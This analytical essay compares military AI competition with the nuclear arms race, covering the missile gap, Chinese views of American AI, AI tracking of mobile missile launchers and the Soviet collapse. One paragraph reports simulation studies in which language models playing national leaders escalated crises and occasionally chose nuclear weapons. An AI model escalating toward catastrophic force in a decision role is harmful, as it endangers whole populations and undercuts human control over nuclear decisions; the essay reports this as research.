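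Unlike nuclear arsenals, most military AI has no point beyond which improvement adds little. Software that spots camouflaged tanks is useful only while it works against the current camouflage, so both sides have to keep improving just to stay level. There are exceptions. For example, once a program can guide a drone over the last kilometre to a truck, a more capable one adds little.

### Makers, users and speed

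*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises three differences that Kissinger and Allison identified. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. AI is also digital rather than physical, and it develops so quickly that the technology may have changed by the time diplomats finish negotiating.

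Companies helped to build the atomic bomb. DuPont, for example, built the reactors that made its plutonium, but it worked in secret for a single customer. AI companies have millions of customers and decide for themselves when to release a model. American private investment in AI reached $109.1 billion in 2024, almost twelve times China's, according to the Stanford data that Cai uses. Ding and Jiang expect the search for profit to drive firms into mass production, which cuts prices and spreads the technology. This makes the competition harder for governments to slow down, even if they agree to. But companies can also hold the military back. In 2018 Google decided to give up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analyses drone video, after its employees objected.

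AI's civilian uses make it hard to renounce altogether. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but the uranium in a typical power station's fuel is less than 5 percent uranium-235, while a uranium bomb needs about 90 percent, so inspectors can watch for enrichment beyond civilian levels. AI has no comparable dividing line, since a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's. No government will give up building such models, so any restraint has to apply to what armies deploy or how they use it.

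AI also spreads more easily than nuclear weapons, which only nine states have eighty years after the first test. Su and Jia borrow a distinction from Denis Hayes, who thought nuclear power needed central control while solar power suited loose, local management. They put AI in the same category as solar power. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released strong open models despite American limits on chip exports, though they concede that this does not necessarily prove China has broken the blockade. More participants make a race harder to stabilise, as the three-state version of Richardson's model showed. But quick spread also makes being first less valuable, because a lead of a few months brings little advantage.

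Military AI becomes obsolete faster than nuclear weapons. American B-52 bombers entered service in 1955 and still carry nuclear missiles. If leads in military AI wear off quickly, rapid obsolescence encourages steady spending but discourages stockpiling, because stored software soon goes out of date. Not all Chinese officers expect leads to wear off quickly, however. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University argued in 2016 that an army could catch up in mechanization by buying equipment, and in informatization given time, but that one that fell behind in intelligentization (the military use of AI) might never catch up, because a war could come first. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) quotes him as one of the most widely read Chinese authors on the subject. If he is right, rapid obsolescence makes racing much more likely.

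### The case against the analogy, and the reply

Su and Jia find two errors in the nuclear analogy, one of which they call the disruptive-technology error. They say a sound analogy matches the underlying structure of two things, whereas AI and nuclear technology are alike mainly in that each stood out from the other technologies of its time, which is also true of the printing press and penicillin. In their account, the risk from nuclear technology is a problem of unequal information, because inspectors know what they are looking for but not where it is. With AI, nobody can say in advance what the dangers are, a condition they call "common ignorance".

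They think the analogy is harmful because it persuades governments to treat all AI as a security matter. Research then becomes secret, which slows it down, and other fields lose funding, though one of them may hold the next great technology. They point out that many scholars doubted AI's importance until 2022.

Su and Jia call the other mistake the Cold War error. The Soviet and American blocs barely traded with each other, while today's China and United States depend on each other's supply chains and coexist with several other powers. Talk of a technology contest that must be won hardens both governments' positions, and Su and Jia accuse American hawks of choosing the Cold War analogy for that purpose. The analogy also reminds poorer countries of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which closed the nuclear club to latecomers. Countries that expect similar rules for AI have a reason to develop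 military AI quickly, before anyone writes those rules.

This argument is persuasive about AI in general but less so about weapons. They compare the two technologies on research, risk and regulation, but say little about autonomous weapons or command systems, where one state's purchase can frighten another. Their evidence that the analogy encourages racing is also thin. They cite an American plan of January 2025 to restrict exports of advanced chips, which they say bears the marks of the Cold War, but Washington had many other reasons for the plan and dropped it four months later. Trade doesn't reliably prevent arms races either. Britain and Germany were important trading partners while they were building dreadnoughts.

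Su and Jia suggest milder comparisons, such as electricity, the steam engine or the internet for the public, and food safety for regulators. These are better guides than nuclear weapons to how AI will change an economy. Su and Jia note that electrification took about fifty years to raise productivity, a useful warning to anyone who expects a quick military revolution. But no two hostile governments have ever agreed to limit electricity.

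The best reason for keeping the nuclear analogy is that nuclear arms control is the longest record of rival superpowers reaching agreements that each could check. The relationship between two enemies carries over to AI because it does not depend on the kind of weapon they have. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, give this reason and two weaker ones. They think military AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, which assumes part of what is in dispute. They also note that AI researchers already understand deterrence, which is merely convenient. They concede that arms control in its present form is not ready for AI, because no test of an AI system convinces experts in the way a radiation measurement does. The record of nuclear agreements has also got worse, since New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February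 2026.

Su and Jia say that people study history to avoid repeating mistakes as well as to copy successes, and one mistake from the nuclear race had little to do with the physics of the bomb.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that Moscow would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) attributes this "missile gap" to Soviet secrecy and deceptive announcements, poor intelligence and biased analysis, as well as to the real success of the tests. The supposed gap came from comparing the missiles the United States had planned with a guess at what the Soviet Union might build. Washington had already had a similar scare over Soviet bombers, which turned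 out to be false.

In December 1957 American intelligence judged that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and might be a crash effort, according to a 1975 CIA history. By early 1960 the official forecast was that the Soviet Union would have 35 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. In the *National Intelligence Estimate* that the State Department later published, the Air Force's intelligence chief expected a number near the top of that range. In spring 1960 a small group of military and intelligence analysts reported finding only one working ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan.

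The agencies continued to disagree. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, Air Force analysts claimed that there could be hundreds of Soviet ICBMs, while CIA analysts put the number at no more than a dozen. There were actually four, so the forecast for 1961 was 35 to 50 times too high.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and Day rejects the popular story that he was kept uninformed until he became president. *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, a 1968 CIA talking paper, argued that the agency's estimates had contributed to the scare but had not caused it, and blamed the impression that the Soviet surge made on analysts, politicians and the public. The agency was defending its own record, but its argument is probably fair, since the public alarm began with Sputnik and a forecast of 35 missiles would not have caused it alone.

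Late in 1961, spies, intercepted communications and photographs established that the gap actually favoured the United States. By then, Bird and Bird write, Washington had started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for strategic attack. Better intelligence gave it a basis for sorting them out in 1962 and 1963, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which suggests that an exaggerated estimate can have effects even after it is corrected.

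### What Chinese experts believe about American AI

In 2020 CSET compared Chinese writing on American AI with the missile gap. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* examined 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities. These writers tended to overestimate American military AI compared with what was publicly known. Some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and of forces equipped with intelligentized weapons.

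Most of the experts also thought that AI would make the nuclear balance less stable. They worried that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems or leave it less time to respond to an attack. The American technologies that worried them most were all non-nuclear: the AGM-158C anti-ship missile, programs that find and exploit software flaws, and software for training and decision support.

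One weakness of the finding is that CSET checked the Chinese estimates against open sources, and the Pentagon doesn't publish everything it has. A Chinese engineer who credited the United States with a secret system would count as mistaken even if the system existed. The error also had a different source than in the missile gap. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bluffed, while the Pentagon publishes ambitious plans because it needs money from Congress. Chinese readers may have taken some of those plans for achievements.

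Later research finds the same mood but gives less information about the error. Zeng searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles and studied the 140 that appeared between 1988 and 2022. Interest was minimal until 2015. The articles were mostly about catching up with the United States, and very few writers urged caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI could harm the PLA's modernization. As Zeng acknowledges, people who write about military AI tend to be its advocates, so the sample probably overstates the urgency in the PLA as a whole.

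Chinese claims in the late 2010s that the United States was ahead weren't necessarily mistaken, because it did lead in most of the things that can be counted. Zeng doesn't compare those claims with actual American forces, and Bresnick thinks it is difficult to compare the two militaries directly. Bresnick's reading of 59 later Chinese articles documents Chinese doubts about China, which fit the pattern of overrating a rival but don't prove that the writers overrate America.

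The American side looks similar. Zeng describes a popular belief in Washington that China has already won, and cites the Pentagon's former software chief, who said so in 2021. Zeng thinks such talk helped bring about the Biden administration's limits on chip exports to China. On a Lawfare podcast, Bresnick said he had asked people in government and business why they thought China cared less than America about the risks of AI, and had never been quite satisfied with their answers. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, he lists reasons for doubting China's strength, including its dependence on foreign chips and the PLA's centralized command, and asks Americans to "right-size the threat". The Pentagon officials who felt behind after the 2025 Beijing parade may be right, but a parade gives little idea of how well the equipment on display works.

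There is fair evidence that Chinese experts overestimated American AI up to 2020, but for later years there are only signs that each side worries about being behind. Mutual exaggeration could still be dangerous. In Richardson's model, a state that believes its rival has twice as many weapons as it does reacts twice as strongly. The mild pair from the previous section, which settled at 100 units each, would race without limit if each overestimated the other by more than a factor of two, or if only one overestimated the other by more than a factor of four. Satellites eventually corrected the mistaken belief in a missile gap, but they cannot measure a rival's software.

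### Finding the missiles

AI could also restart the nuclear competition by making older weapons easier to find. Because China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, its deterrent depends on the missiles that would survive an attack, some of which it hides on trucks and submarines. Ding and Jiang argue that American software could sift satellite pictures, signals and sensor data fast enough to track them. They cite an earlier account by the American scholars Austin Long and Brendan Green, in which stealth drones drop sensors over an enemy's territory and computers combine the data to track its mobile launchers as they move. Better missile defences would then have to intercept only the missiles that survived a first strike. In a crisis, each side would know that the United States might gain by striking first.

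To estimate how well such a system would have to work, suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each launcher.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | Chance that no warhead lands if defences stop half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 61% |
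| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 95% |

Even an attacker with good defences who destroys 99 percent of the launchers has a 39 percent risk of losing at least one city. This assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which is unrealistic. One kind of camouflage might fool the software everywhere, and one break-in to the launchers' communications might reveal them all, so total failure and total success are both more likely than the table shows.

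The evidence that anyone is close to such a system is weak. Much of what Ding and Jiang say about it is about what "may" happen. They cite press reports of a secret American programme that uses AI to anticipate missile launches. Researchers at the University of Missouri trained software to find suspected Chinese air-defence sites in satellite images, but those sites are far easier to find than a truck that can hide in a tunnel. Pathfinder, an American early-warning programme, has shown that it can track small drones. Other items on Ding and Jiang's list, such as new data storage in a nuclear command system, are ordinary modernization.

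Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radio waves and most light, so searchers have to listen for them. AI can pick out the sound of a faint engine from background noise, but only if a microphone is close enough. Ding and Jiang's closest example is a series of Pentagon experiments that, among other things, used AI to predict the movements of submarines and missiles. Experiments on paper or in simulation don't show that AI can find a real submarine.

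Shorter decision times are dangerous even if neither side can find the other's nuclear forces. If leaders fear that an attack could cripple their command systems within minutes, they may want to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles land, and a false alarm could then start a war. The United States says that a human will always decide on nuclear use, and China agreed to the same principle in 2024. But Ding and Jiang argue that a person with only a few minutes to decide may simply approve whatever a machine recommends with high confidence. They cite operators of Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people in Gaza as suspected targets, who said they did little more than approve its choices. They also cite work at Carnegie Mellon University that cut the time for a military decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds, though it appears to concern ordinary battlefield targeting.

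Language models have done badly in the few experiments on crisis decisions. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five commercial models played national leaders in simulated crises. All of them escalated at first, and in rare cases some chose nuclear weapons. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the problem. These results are a good reason to keep chatbots away from such decisions, but they come from games and are not evidence that any government plans to hand decisions over to chatbots.

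AI could also make nuclear forces safer. Ding and Jiang want China to use it for early warning, because earlier and more accurate information gives leaders more time and makes them less likely to act on a mistake. Software that searches for launchers can also help their owners learn which patterns reveal them.

For now, AI affects the nuclear balance mainly through what planners fear it will do. CSET suggested that the United States weigh the drawbacks before building a system that tracks Chinese mobile launchers autonomously, but said it was unclear whether China would hold back in return. Ding and Jiang present China's newer missiles, including the mobile DF-41, as a response to American threats to its second-strike capability. China was flight-testing the DF-41 by 2012, several years before its officers took much interest in AI, so older worries about American missile defences and precision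 weapons must explain most of that response.

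## Whether the arms race brought down the Soviet Union

The nuclear arms race ended when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, at which point it still had about 12,000 strategic nuclear warheads and 50,000 tanks. Paul Dibb, a former head of Australian defence intelligence, noted in The Strategist's *The China threat and lessons from the collapse of the Soviet Union* (2021) that many Americans believe they caused the collapse by outspending the Russians. Chinese leaders treat the collapse as a warning, so it matters whether that belief is true.

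Paul Kennedy, a British historian at Yale, set out the general theory in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He argued that a country's military power depends in the long run on how productive it is compared with its rivals, and that economies grow at different speeds. A leading power takes on allies, bases and colonies while it is rich. If others then grow faster, the same commitments take up more of its income and leave less to invest, so it falls further behind. Kennedy called this imperial overstretch. For example, a state that spends 5 percent of its output to match a rival of the same size must spend 10 percent once the rival's economy is twice as large, if the rival still spends 5 percent.

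His examples ran from Habsburg Spain to the British Empire, but a 38-page section on the United States attracted the most debate, according to War on the Rocks (2015). Kennedy himself recalled in the New Statesman (2023) that the Soviet Union still appeared secure when the book came out. People who apply overstretch to the Soviet collapse need four premises:

1. The Soviet Union carried a far heavier defence burden than the United States.
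2. American policy made that burden heavier in the 1980s.
3. The burden caused the Soviet economy to decline.
4. The decline caused the state to collapse.

The evidence for these premises gets weaker further down the list.

### How heavy the burden was

The Soviet government published a single annual figure for defence, which left out weapons research and nuclear warheads. The CIA therefore made its own estimate by counting tanks, ships and soldiers and multiplying each number by a price. Beaver (2024), in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, describes how analysts listed the parts of a T-72 tank and worked out what the parts and labour would cost in the United States. This gave a dollar figure for comparing the two militaries. To calculate the burden on the Soviet economy, the analysts also needed ruble prices, which were much harder to find.

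The CIA at first badly underestimated what the Soviet military cost. *Soviet defense spending* (Firth and Noren, 1998) gives a full history of the estimates, and *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* (Noren) gives a shorter one. Until 1976 the CIA put defence at less than 8 percent of Soviet output. That year it raised the figure to between 11 and 13 percent. About nine-tenths of the increase came from better information about prices and costs, and very little from finding more weapons. The Soviet military was therefore no stronger than Washington had thought, but it cost the country much more. Members of Congress lost confidence in the estimates, though the higher figure was bad news for Moscow.

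A second revision, in 1983, cut the estimated growth rate. Analysts found that weapons purchases had been flat since the mid-1970s, but senior CIA and Pentagon officials resisted the finding because Ronald Reagan's military build-up was gathering pace. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute relied on official Soviet statistics and reported spending of about $63 billion a year for the early 1970s, less than half the CIA's figure. According to Beaver, it later raised its numbers substantially without explaining why. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) collects estimates that put military spending at up to 20 percent of output, the highest based on the share of Soviet workers in the defence sector.

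| Estimate | Period | Share of Soviet output |
|---|---|---|
| CIA before the 1976 revision | Early 1970s | Under 8% |
| CIA after the 1976 revision | 1970–75 | 11–13% |
| CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency | Early 1980s | 15–17% |
| Noren, CIA data in constant 1982 prices | 1960–90 | 14–16% |
| Brooks and Wohlforth, several sources | Early 1980s | 15–20% |

The joint estimate comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, which put the American share at 6.7 percent in the mid-1980s. The Soviet burden was therefore between two and three times the American one. Brooks and Wohlforth write that it was at least four times as heavy, but even with their highest estimate of the Soviet share, the American share would have to be 5 percent or less.

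Most of the remaining disagreement is about the size of the Soviet economy. The CIA calculated that the Soviet military programmes of 1983 would have cost $235 billion in the United States, compared with American spending of $204 billion. If the United States was spending about 6 percent of its output, and the Soviet economy was 57 percent as large as America's (the CIA's estimate for 1970, when the ratio peaked), the Soviet Union would have been spending about 12 percent of its output. If the Soviet economy was only a third as large as America's, the share would have been about 21 percent. This is a crude check, because dollar prices count a Soviet conscript at an American soldier's pay. But many economists think the CIA overestimated Soviet output, which makes the higher figures in the table more plausible.

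It is less clear whether the military burden was rising. It hardly changed after 1960 in constant prices, but it rose in the early 1980s in current prices, probably because weapons were becoming more expensive relative to other goods.

### Cost imposition and Star Wars

Cost imposition is a strategy of leading a rival to spend on what it can least afford. Andrew Marshall set out much of the thinking in a 1972 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, and then ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for four decades. He wanted the United States to compete where it was strong and where a Soviet reply would be expensive. Bombers were the standard example. The Soviet Union had enormous borders, so a fairly small number of American bombers that could fly in low gave it a reason to maintain radars, fighters and missiles along all of them. That spending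 left less money for missiles aimed at America.

The Soviet Union had spent heavily on air defence since the early 1950s, long before Marshall's report. American bombers probably helped to keep that spending high, but nobody can say how much less Moscow would have spent against a different American force.

Reagan's officials wanted to put pressure on the whole Soviet economy. A May 1982 directive aimed to make the Soviet Union bear the brunt of its economic shortcomings, and Washington tried to limit its access to Western credit and technology. But the same directive called for restraint in Soviet military spending, which doesn't fit well with a plan to make Moscow overspend.

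Soviet spending didn't follow the American build-up closely either. In Noren's account, Soviet weapons purchases were flat from 1975 to 1984, although American spending had begun to rise in the late 1970s. Soviet purchases grew quickly from 1985 to 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and then fell sharply. Noren leaves open how much of the growth the American build-up caused. In terms of Richardson's equations, Soviet fatigue seems to have outweighed Soviet reaction for most of the period.

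The best-known claim about cost imposition is that the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to keep up with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a US research programme on shooting down ballistic missiles, partly with lasers and interceptors in space. Reagan announced it in March 1983, and critics nicknamed it Star Wars. The claim is easier to check than most claims about the Cold War because Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Party's Central Committee, kept copies of official documents and notes. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) uses Kataev's papers to reconstruct the Soviet response.

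The Soviet Union at first hardly responded to Reagan's missile defence plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The commission that supervised the arms industry planned about 20 meetings for the summer of 1983, none on anything connected with the plan. A group of experts under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov then concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The arms industry was keener to respond, since SDI helped it argue for funding its own projects. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research packages, D-20 for ground-based defences and SK-1000 for weapons in space.

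On paper the packages rivalled SDI, but most of the projects in them already existed. The Skif laser satellite, for example, dated from 1976. SK-1000 also included the Mir space station and ordinary communications satellites, probably because its managers hoped for more reliable funding. The leadership promised only to research a missile defence by 1995, not to deploy one. By the time a test version of Skif was ready in 1987, Gorbachev was negotiating limits on space weapons, and officials cancelled every experiment that resembled a weapons test. The satellite launched in May, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit, and work on Skif had stopped by September.

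Meanwhile Soviet planners had found a cheaper answer. Two days after Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, asked for ways to defeat an American missile shield, and by July 1987 it had a detailed programme. New missiles would burn out sooner, giving the defence less time to hit them, and would spin so that a laser couldn't heat one spot. They would also release decoys, and other weapons would attack American satellites. Most of this used proven technology. Much of it remained a contingency plan, but three of the projects had reached flight tests by 1990.

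Podvig concludes that the Soviet response to SDI probably put no measurable stress on the economy. He infers this from how few of the projects were new and how far they got, without adding up their cost in rubles, so some extra spending is possible. But to raise the defence burden from 15 to 16 percent of output, the response would have had to cost a fifteenth of all Soviet military spending. Paper studies and three test programmes can't have cost nearly that much.

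SDI was also a poor way to impose costs on the Soviet Union. Noren recalls that the Pentagon, using CIA figures, had calculated decades earlier that for every extra dollar the Soviet Union spent on attacking forces, the United States would have to spend three to protect 70 percent of its industry. Podvig's findings suggest that this was still roughly true in the 1980s. The Soviet Union started work on better missiles, including a warhead that glides through the atmosphere. Russia tested the warhead again in 2004 and presented it as a response to a later American missile defence.

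SDI may still have influenced Soviet leaders by making them fear the cost of competing. Gerold Yonas, its first chief scientist, thinks the programme played some role in the end of the Soviet Union, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. The best evidence for his view is Gorbachev's warning to the Politburo, a week before the Reykjavik meeting, that the country would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". Brooks and Wohlforth quote this as proof that economic pressure drove his diplomacy, and it does show that he feared future costs. But he was talking about the arms race as a whole, and SDI itself obstructed a settlement. At Reykjavik he offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons, then withdrew the offer because Reagan would not limit the programme. A year later, once his experts had their countermeasures, he dropped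 his demand for limits on SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

### Whether the burden slowed the economy

The CIA estimated that Soviet output grew by about 5 percent a year between 1953 and 1975. By 1984 its analysts were forecasting roughly 2 percent. The defence burden stayed between 14 and 16 percent of output over most of that time, so it can't by itself explain why growth fell so far.

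The defence burden could still have done cumulative harm, because money spent on tanks could not be invested in factories. As a rough calculation, suppose that Soviet leaders had cut the burden by 8 percentage points, to about the American level, and invested all the savings. If the country's capital (its factories, machines and buildings) was worth three years' output, it would have grown by an extra 2.7 percent a year. Noren illustrates the CIA's growth models with a case in which 1 percent more capital raises output by a quarter of a percent. On that basis, the Soviet economy would have grown about 0.7 percentage points faster at first, recovering between a fifth and a quarter of the growth it had lost.

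That may be too optimistic, because CIA analysts found in 1970 that returns on new Soviet investment were falling quickly. It may also be too pessimistic, because the armed forces took many of the best scientists and engineers, whom civilian industry needed more than it needed buildings. The CIA reached a similar result by a different method in 1966, estimating that a 13 percent cut in military spending would do little for growth but rather more for consumers.

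The United States also grew under a heavy defence burden. *American Grand Strategy* (2015), a Foreign Policy Research Institute essay that argues America could afford a larger military, notes that the country spent more than 10 percent of its output on defence in the 1950s and still had robust growth for most of the postwar period. The Soviet economy grew fastest in the 1950s too, when its defence burden was falling from 24 percent to 14. So a very heavy burden may do real damage, but a burden of around 15 percent doesn't have to stop an otherwise healthy economy from growing.

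The Soviet economy was unhealthy. Central planners had achieved rapid growth by adding workers and machines, and both became harder to add. Factories earned bonuses for meeting quantity targets, so managers had little reason to save materials or try new methods. In 1983 CIA analysts attributed the latest slowdown mainly to shortages of raw materials, slower growth in energy supplies and congested railways. They included the priority given to the military in a longer list of contributing causes.

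Kennedy's theory covers foreign commitments as well as weapons, and the Soviet Union's commitments were becoming more expensive. Brooks and Wohlforth report that foreign aid alone cost about 2 percent of output at the beginning of the 1980s. The Soviet Union also sold its Eastern European allies energy and raw materials that would have earned more on the world market, and got low-quality goods in return. Brooks and Wohlforth call the Soviet case arguably the worst overstretch in modern history. These commitments were a serious drain on the economy, which would have been in trouble even without them.

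### From decline to collapse

Brooks and Wohlforth try to explain why Moscow retreated from the Cold War, not why the Soviet state broke up. In the decade before Gorbachev took power, the Soviet economy grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than the American one. Before the First World War, Britain's growth lagged Germany's by 0.8 points, which was enough to alarm British leaders and change their foreign policy. Moscow was in a worse position because it had only one main rival to compare itself with, and it had never come close to matching that rival's economy. It was also missing the electronics revolution. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made more than 8.6 million. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that these pressures drove the retreat and that Gorbachev's new ideas were largely a product of them.

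The historian Mark Kramer objected that Soviet leaders were already alarmed about decline in 1980, yet none of Gorbachev's predecessors would have considered the liberalizing steps he took. Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, thinks evidence from Poland answers this objection. In December 1981, when the independent trade union Solidarity threatened communist rule in Poland, the KGB chief Yuri Andropov told the Politburo that Soviet troops would not go in even if Solidarity won, and nobody disagreed. Trachtenberg believes that Soviet leaders had been aware of the economic trouble since the late 1960s and that it may have been moderating their foreign policy ever since.

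If he is right, economic decline explains much of the Soviet retreat abroad but is harder to blame for the collapse. The leadership had lived with decline for almost twenty years without losing control at home. Cutting commitments is also a sensible way for an overstretched power to survive, as Britain showed after 1945.

A new combination of bad luck and bad policy hurt the Soviet economy in the late 1980s. The price of oil, the country's most important export, roughly halved in 1986. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster happened the same year, and an earthquake devastated Armenia in 1988. Noren cites an estimate that unusually bad weather cost Soviet farms 30 billion rubles between 1984 and 1987, about 6 percent of their production.

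Gorbachev's reforms made matters worse. His campaign against alcohol cost the state a large part of its revenue. He loosened central control over factories before there were markets to replace it, and wages rose faster than the supply of goods, so shortages spread. Earlier leaders had also failed to raise living standards, but they had suppressed public complaints. Under glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, people could complain in print and in the streets.

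Nationalism then broke up the state. The Baltic republics wanted independence, and others followed. In 1991 the governments of the republics refused to pay into the central budget. Hardliners attempted a coup that August and gave up after three days, partly because soldiers and officials were unwilling to fight for a system that many of them no longer believed in. On 1 December more than 90 percent of voters in Ukraine chose independence, and by the end of the month the Soviet Union had dissolved. None of these events required an arms race, although a richer government would have had more to offer the republics.

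The historian Vladislav Zubok, whose book *Collapse* Dibb summarizes, regards Gorbachev's character and decisions as a major cause of the Soviet collapse. In this view, the system could have struggled on for decades under another leader, as North Korea has. Nobody can test that, but North Korea does show that a poor country with an enormous army can survive for a long time.

Historians still disagree about the fundamental cause of the Soviet collapse. Most accept that military spending was a heavy drain on an economy whose main problem was central planning, and that neither Reagan's build-up nor SDI bankrupted the country. Most also think Gorbachev's reforms turned a slow decline into a collapse that few people in 1985 had reason to expect. They disagree more about how far American pressure pushed Gorbachev into reform, which is the most plausible way the arms race could have contributed.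 He wanted to escape a competition he thought the country would lose, and that gave him one more reason to attempt reforms that he then could not control.

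## What China learned from the Soviet collapse, and whether it applies to AI

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Chinese Communist Party had its research institutes study why. Foreign analysts often say the Party learned to stay out of an arms race with the United States. Some Chinese scholars now argue that the United States wants to draw China into one, as they believe it did with the Soviet Union. If they are right, it would be prudent for China to hold back on some kinds of military AI.

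### What the Party blamed

David Shambaugh, an American political scientist, read many of the Chinese studies of the Soviet collapse for his book *China's Communist Party* (2008). He found that they blamed many economic, political, cultural and foreign causes, of which military overspending was only one. In his account, the Party mainly learned to fear a stagnant economy, a rigid ideology, an entrenched elite, dormant Party branches and isolation from the rest of the world.

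*China's Greatest Fear*, a 2016 article in The National Interest by the American defence analyst Harry Kazianis, relays an earlier survey that divides Chinese scholars of the Soviet collapse into three camps. Conservatives blamed Mikhail Gorbachev, and a 2011 book from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) traced the collapse to the corruption of the Soviet communists under him. Reformers blamed stagnation, mismanagement and dogma. The third camp blamed the West, but its writers worried more about American pressure for regime change than about American military spending.

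In December 2012, a few weeks after he became general secretary, Xi Jinping gave officials in Guangdong his explanation of the Soviet collapse. The Party did not publish the speech, but extracts reached journalists abroad. Xi said that the Soviet party's convictions had wavered, that it had let the army slip from its control, and that nobody had been man enough to resist at the end. The next month he told senior officials that Soviet communists had lost the ideological struggle by repudiating Lenin, Stalin and their own history, and he again cited the loss of the army. The Party journal Qiushi printed that speech in 2019. He did not blame the arms race in either speech.

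Outsiders give the arms race more weight. Saunders (2019), who studies the Chinese military at America's National Defense University, told a US congressional commission that Party leaders had concluded that overspending on the military at the expense of the economy was a major factor in the Soviet collapse. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College in California, writes in *China Can't Win an Arms Race With the US* that Chinese researchers counted the arms race among Moscow's biggest mistakes. The journalist Lingling Wei reported in July 2025, citing policy advisers in Beijing, that Xi faults the Soviet Union for staking its economy on heavy industry, energy and weapons. The advisers told her that Xi's answer is to make everything from raw materials to finished goods at home while selling to the whole world.

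These accounts are compatible if the Party sees military spending as a symptom of a lopsided economy, and as far less important to the collapse than ideology and control of the army. Xi's account is not an argument for a small defence budget, since a leader who thinks the Soviet party fell because its soldiers didn't defend it has good reason to pay his own soldiers well.

### Deng's decision

China adopted the policy that looks most like a lesson from the Soviet collapse six years before the collapse. In June 1985 Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, told the Central Military Commission that a world war was unlikely for a long time and that China would cut its forces by a million. Modern equipment would have to wait until the economy could pay for it. According to the government's 2008 defence white paper, military spending fell from 4.6 percent of output in 1978 to 1.74 percent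 in 1987, because the military budget grew by 3.5 percent a year while the economy grew four times as fast in money terms.

Deng may have had the Soviet burden in mind, but he had enough reasons at home. China was very poor, and Mao had spent enormous sums moving factories inland in case of war.

The double-digit military budget rises that began in 1989 continued throughout the years when the Party was studying the Soviet collapse. China could afford them because the economy was growing about as fast. According to Saunders, the official military budget stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 percent of output in the two decades to 2018, and its share of government spending fell to about 5 percent. In practice the Party has let military spending grow with the economy but not faster, which restrains spending only when growth slows.

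### The argument that America sets traps

Xu Ruojie of CASS and Wang Siyu of Shanghai International Studies University give the fullest Chinese version of the trap argument. *How Competitive Strategy Guides and Shapes Great-Power Military Competition* (Xu and Wang, 2024), published in a Chinese journal of Russian and East European studies, examines what the Pentagon under Ronald Reagan called competitive strategy, an approach centred on cost imposition that Andrew Marshall had sketched in 1972. Xu and Wang call it a strategic trap, in which one state finds a field where it has a lasting advantage, pressures its rival into competing there, and waits until the rival gives up or runs out of resources.

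Xu and Wang describe several techniques the United States used against the Soviet Union. Washington projected an image of superiority, above all with SDI, Reagan's missile-defence programme, whether or not the technology worked. It published new battlefield doctrines built on microelectronics so that Soviet generals would copy them. It also stopped its allies from selling Moscow machine tools and electronic components, which made copying slow and expensive. They call the result a "competition black hole", in which the Soviet military sector took up 15 to 25 percent of output. Because the research stayed secret, civilian industry gained almost nothing from it.

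Xu and Wang's history is weaker than their theory. They reject the triumphalist story that Reagan brought down the Soviet Union, on the sensible ground that nobody has reliable Soviet figures. Yet they conclude that the long race wore the Soviet Union out and indirectly caused its collapse. They also say that Moscow began pouring resources into a race over SDI in 1983, whereas the Kataev papers show that it mostly regrouped existing projects. Their black hole argument is also weakened by an estimate they cite, that the technologies the United States refused to license cost the Soviet Union $500 million to $1 billion a year. That is less than half a percent of the CIA's dollar figure for all Soviet military programmes in 1983.

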